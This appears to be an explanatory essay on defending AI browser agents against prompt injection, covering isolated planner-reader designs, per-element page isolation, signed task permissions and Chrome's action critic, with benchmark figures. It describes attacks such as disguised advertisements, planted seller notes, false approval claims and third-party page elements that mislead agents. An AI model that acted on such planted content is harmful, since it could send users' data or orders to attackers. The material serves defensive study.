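Suppose the seller's note contains a request for the customer's card number. The note may mislead the reader, but the program has no line that types a card number, and the reader can't add one because it can only return a position or a yes or no. This protection doesn't depend on how well either model recognises hostile text, so it would hold even if the reader were a very small model.

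### What false data can still do

The reader can still return a wrong answer to a question in the plan. It might return the position of an older order, so the wrong order would get the new address, or report that the page has no suitable button, which would stop the task. If the user had asked the agent to find the courier's website and redirect the parcel, the reader could return the fake address from the stranger's post, and the program would follow the plan and open the attacker's site.

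Willison describes this problem as a flaw in his original pattern that CaMeL addresses. CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its source and checks a set of rules before each tool call. A rule could, for example, require the user's approval before the agent enters her address on a site it found in a help-page comment. The interpreter sets these labels, so hostile text can't change them through the reader.

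Even a refusal can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case in which the interpreter blocks a request containing private data but lets the attacker see a record of the refusal. If the record includes the request's values, the attacker may learn the private data anyway. In the same case, it is safe to show only which tool the interpreter refused. A developer should therefore keep those values out of any error message an outsider could read.

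CaMeL's rules work best with tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this file to this person". A browser agent's main tool is a click, which might open a menu or place an order. The interpreter can't determine which from the coordinates alone, so the source labels are much less useful on an ordinary website.

### The cost of planning without seeing the screen

A planner that never reads a page has to prepare for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to the desktop benchmark OSWorld. The planner writes a program that looks at the screen, checks a prediction about it and acts only after the check. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark with well-defined tools. About half of each program was fallback code that a given run never used.

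The table shows how often the isolated system completed tasks that each model had completed when it worked alone, without isolation.

| Reader | Tasks completed alone | Completed again on first attempt | Completed again within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

Foerster and colleagues summarise the last result as keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, so someone would have to know which attempt to keep. On a shopping site, five attempts could place five orders. The first-attempt figure of 28.4% is a better guide to ordinary use.

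The table also makes the loss look somewhat larger than it is, because it includes only tasks that the model had completed when working alone. It leaves out any tasks that only the isolated system could complete, and the model alone might fail some of the included tasks if it tried them again.

The researchers ran the isolated system with UI-TARS on all 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. It completed 15.0% on the first attempt, while UI-TARS alone had completed 60 tasks, or 17.7%. Isolation therefore lowered the score by less than three points, but the isolated system also had help from a much stronger planner. The paper's claim that isolation improves small models by up to 19% is based on comparing three attempts by the isolated system with one attempt by UI-TARS alone.

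On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had completed, the isolated system did about equally well with UI-TARS, OpenCUA or Claude as the reader, completing 65.0%, 66.7% and 68.3% of them within five attempts. The choice of planner mattered more. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the next best of nine planners solved 10. A developer could therefore pay for a large planner and use a 7-billion-parameter reader. If the reader runs locally, this division also protects privacy, because the planner's provider doesn't receive the screen.

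The isolated system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, while hiding untrusted results from it, used 29.6 times as many. The variant's scores on the UI-TARS tasks were similar, at 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five, so the more frequent planning wasn't worth the extra tokens.

Foerster and colleagues also tested attacks that make the program take the wrong branch. An attacker who controls an advertisement makes it look like a cookie notice. Many plans include a routine step for dismissing such notices, so the reader may direct that click to the advertisement, which leads to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack for simple image banners but not for more flexible ones. A second model couldn't reliably tell false notices from real ones without also interfering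 with ordinary tasks. The researchers left out CaMeL's rules on data, which are hard to apply to clicks, so the two-model split was tested without the protection those rules add.

### Showing the model one element at a time

An agent can also choose its actions as it reads without letting one part of a page influence its decisions about another. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) tests a system called INTACT that shows the model one page element at a time. The model receives the user's request, the element's text, and a log of earlier actions that contains no other page text. The model then decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option.

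Ordinary code attaches the model's answer to the page element it was asked about and blocks any action that element doesn't support. On an order page, for example, the model would decide separately about a seller's note and the "Change address" button. The note's text could lead the model to try to click the note, but the code would block the click because the note is plain text. That text would not be in the prompt when the model decided about the button.

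Checking every element would be slow, since a large page can have thousands. INTACT first divides the page into sections and has the model choose the one the task needs. Hostile text can influence that choice, so the agent can still end up working in the wrong section and fail.

Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 real web pages. A conventional planner that read the whole page let through 73.1% of the attacks, while INTACT let through 12.8%. The remaining attacks could at most produce a request for the user's consent, because INTACT asks before it acts on third-party content. Protection against these attacks therefore depends on whether users read the requests. Isolation disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks.

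This loss is much smaller than with the fully planned desktop programs, but the tests were also easier. Each test covered a single page and used realistic requests written by a language model. Performance could drop more on longer tasks that depend on comparing several elements or remembering earlier pages.

INTACT also treats everything the site itself delivers as trusted. If the shop stores a seller's note on its own server, the note counts as the shop's content, and the agent wouldn't ask the user before following a link in it. Isolation would still keep the note from affecting other elements. A shop with many outside sellers would need its own way to mark what they wrote.

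### Permission for one task

The systems above limit how hostile text can affect an agent's choices. Another approach is to check each action just before it happens, regardless of why the agent chose it. This can stop a harmful action even if an attacker has tampered with one of the models.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on a pipeline that worked with a database of emails. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information, then to a validator, which approves or rejects the action, and finally to an executor. The executor acts only if it receives a signed, single-use permission that names the task and its scope, and a separate policy allows the action. Neither check uses a language model.

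In the test, the validator was replaced with a tampered version that approved everything. The executor carried out every unsafe action without the checks and none with them.

The attacker in this test also had the secret key for signing permissions, so the signature alone gave no protection. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key issued the permission, so the executor also needs an independent check that the action is allowed. Signatures might still help against an attacker without the key, but the researchers didn't test that.

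The perfect result is limited evidence because there were only 24 unsafe tasks, and the main policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the test. They repeated the experiment with a hand-written list of allowed actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. The experiment shows that software can enforce a correct policy against a tampered validator, but it doesn't test how well people can write a correct policy for a real business.

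In a second attack, a retrieved document falsely stated that someone had already approved the action. This never led to an unsafe action, even without the two checks, but it caused the validator to block 49.1% of legitimate tasks. Adding a model call that removed such statements before the validator read them reduced this to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked those. The false statements were easy to recognise, so the extra model might miss subtler ones more often.

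For the address change, the permission could allow one change to one order's delivery address, using the address in the user's request. It would block a payment, a second address change or a different address. But if a misled reader supplied the order number, the permission could apply to the wrong order and still be valid. The program should get the order number from the user or from the shop's own records.

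Such a permission is harder to enforce on a website than in a database. The executor in the email test received named actions, whereas a web agent might only ask to click at a certain point. The program could instead inspect the request the browser is about to send to the shop, which contains the order number and the new address. Foerster and colleagues think rules on network requests are a natural fit for browser agents, but someone would still need to work out what each site's requests mean.

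### Action checkers in shipped browsers

Google describes a separate model in Chrome, the "user alignment critic", that vets the actions the browser's agent proposes and is isolated from untrusted content. According to Google Cloud, the critic reads only metadata about the proposed action, compares it with the user's goal and can veto it. CaMeL partly inspired the design. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* adds that after a veto the agent must replan or return control to the user.

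The critic gives weaker protection than CaMeL's fixed plan, because Chrome's agent reads the page and may propose a harmful action, which the critic must then detect. Withholding page text from the critic makes it harder to manipulate but also leaves it with less information. It might well detect a payment during an address change, but it would have more trouble detecting that "Save" belongs to the billing form or that a courier's web address came from a stranger's post.

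Google Cloud's statement that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" describes what the critic should do and doesn't include a success rate. To judge the critic, an outside reader would need to know how many harmful actions it misses, how many legitimate ones it blocks, and how both figures change when attackers adapt to it. Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent with and without safeguards, as described earlier, but those figures cover several safeguards and don't show what an action checker contributes.

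Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. CyberInsider describes one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. This could stop an agent from opening a fake courier website, unless the site gets onto one of the lists.

Such limits are less effective against hostile content inside an approved site. Iqbal notes that Chrome's agent hides embedded frames from unrelated sites, but a third party's script can also write text and buttons directly into the main page, which the browser then treats as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, this standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site, and 86% of the pages contained at least one such element. It missed more than 90% of the third-party elements that accept text or submit forms, through which an agent could send a customer's details to the wrong place.
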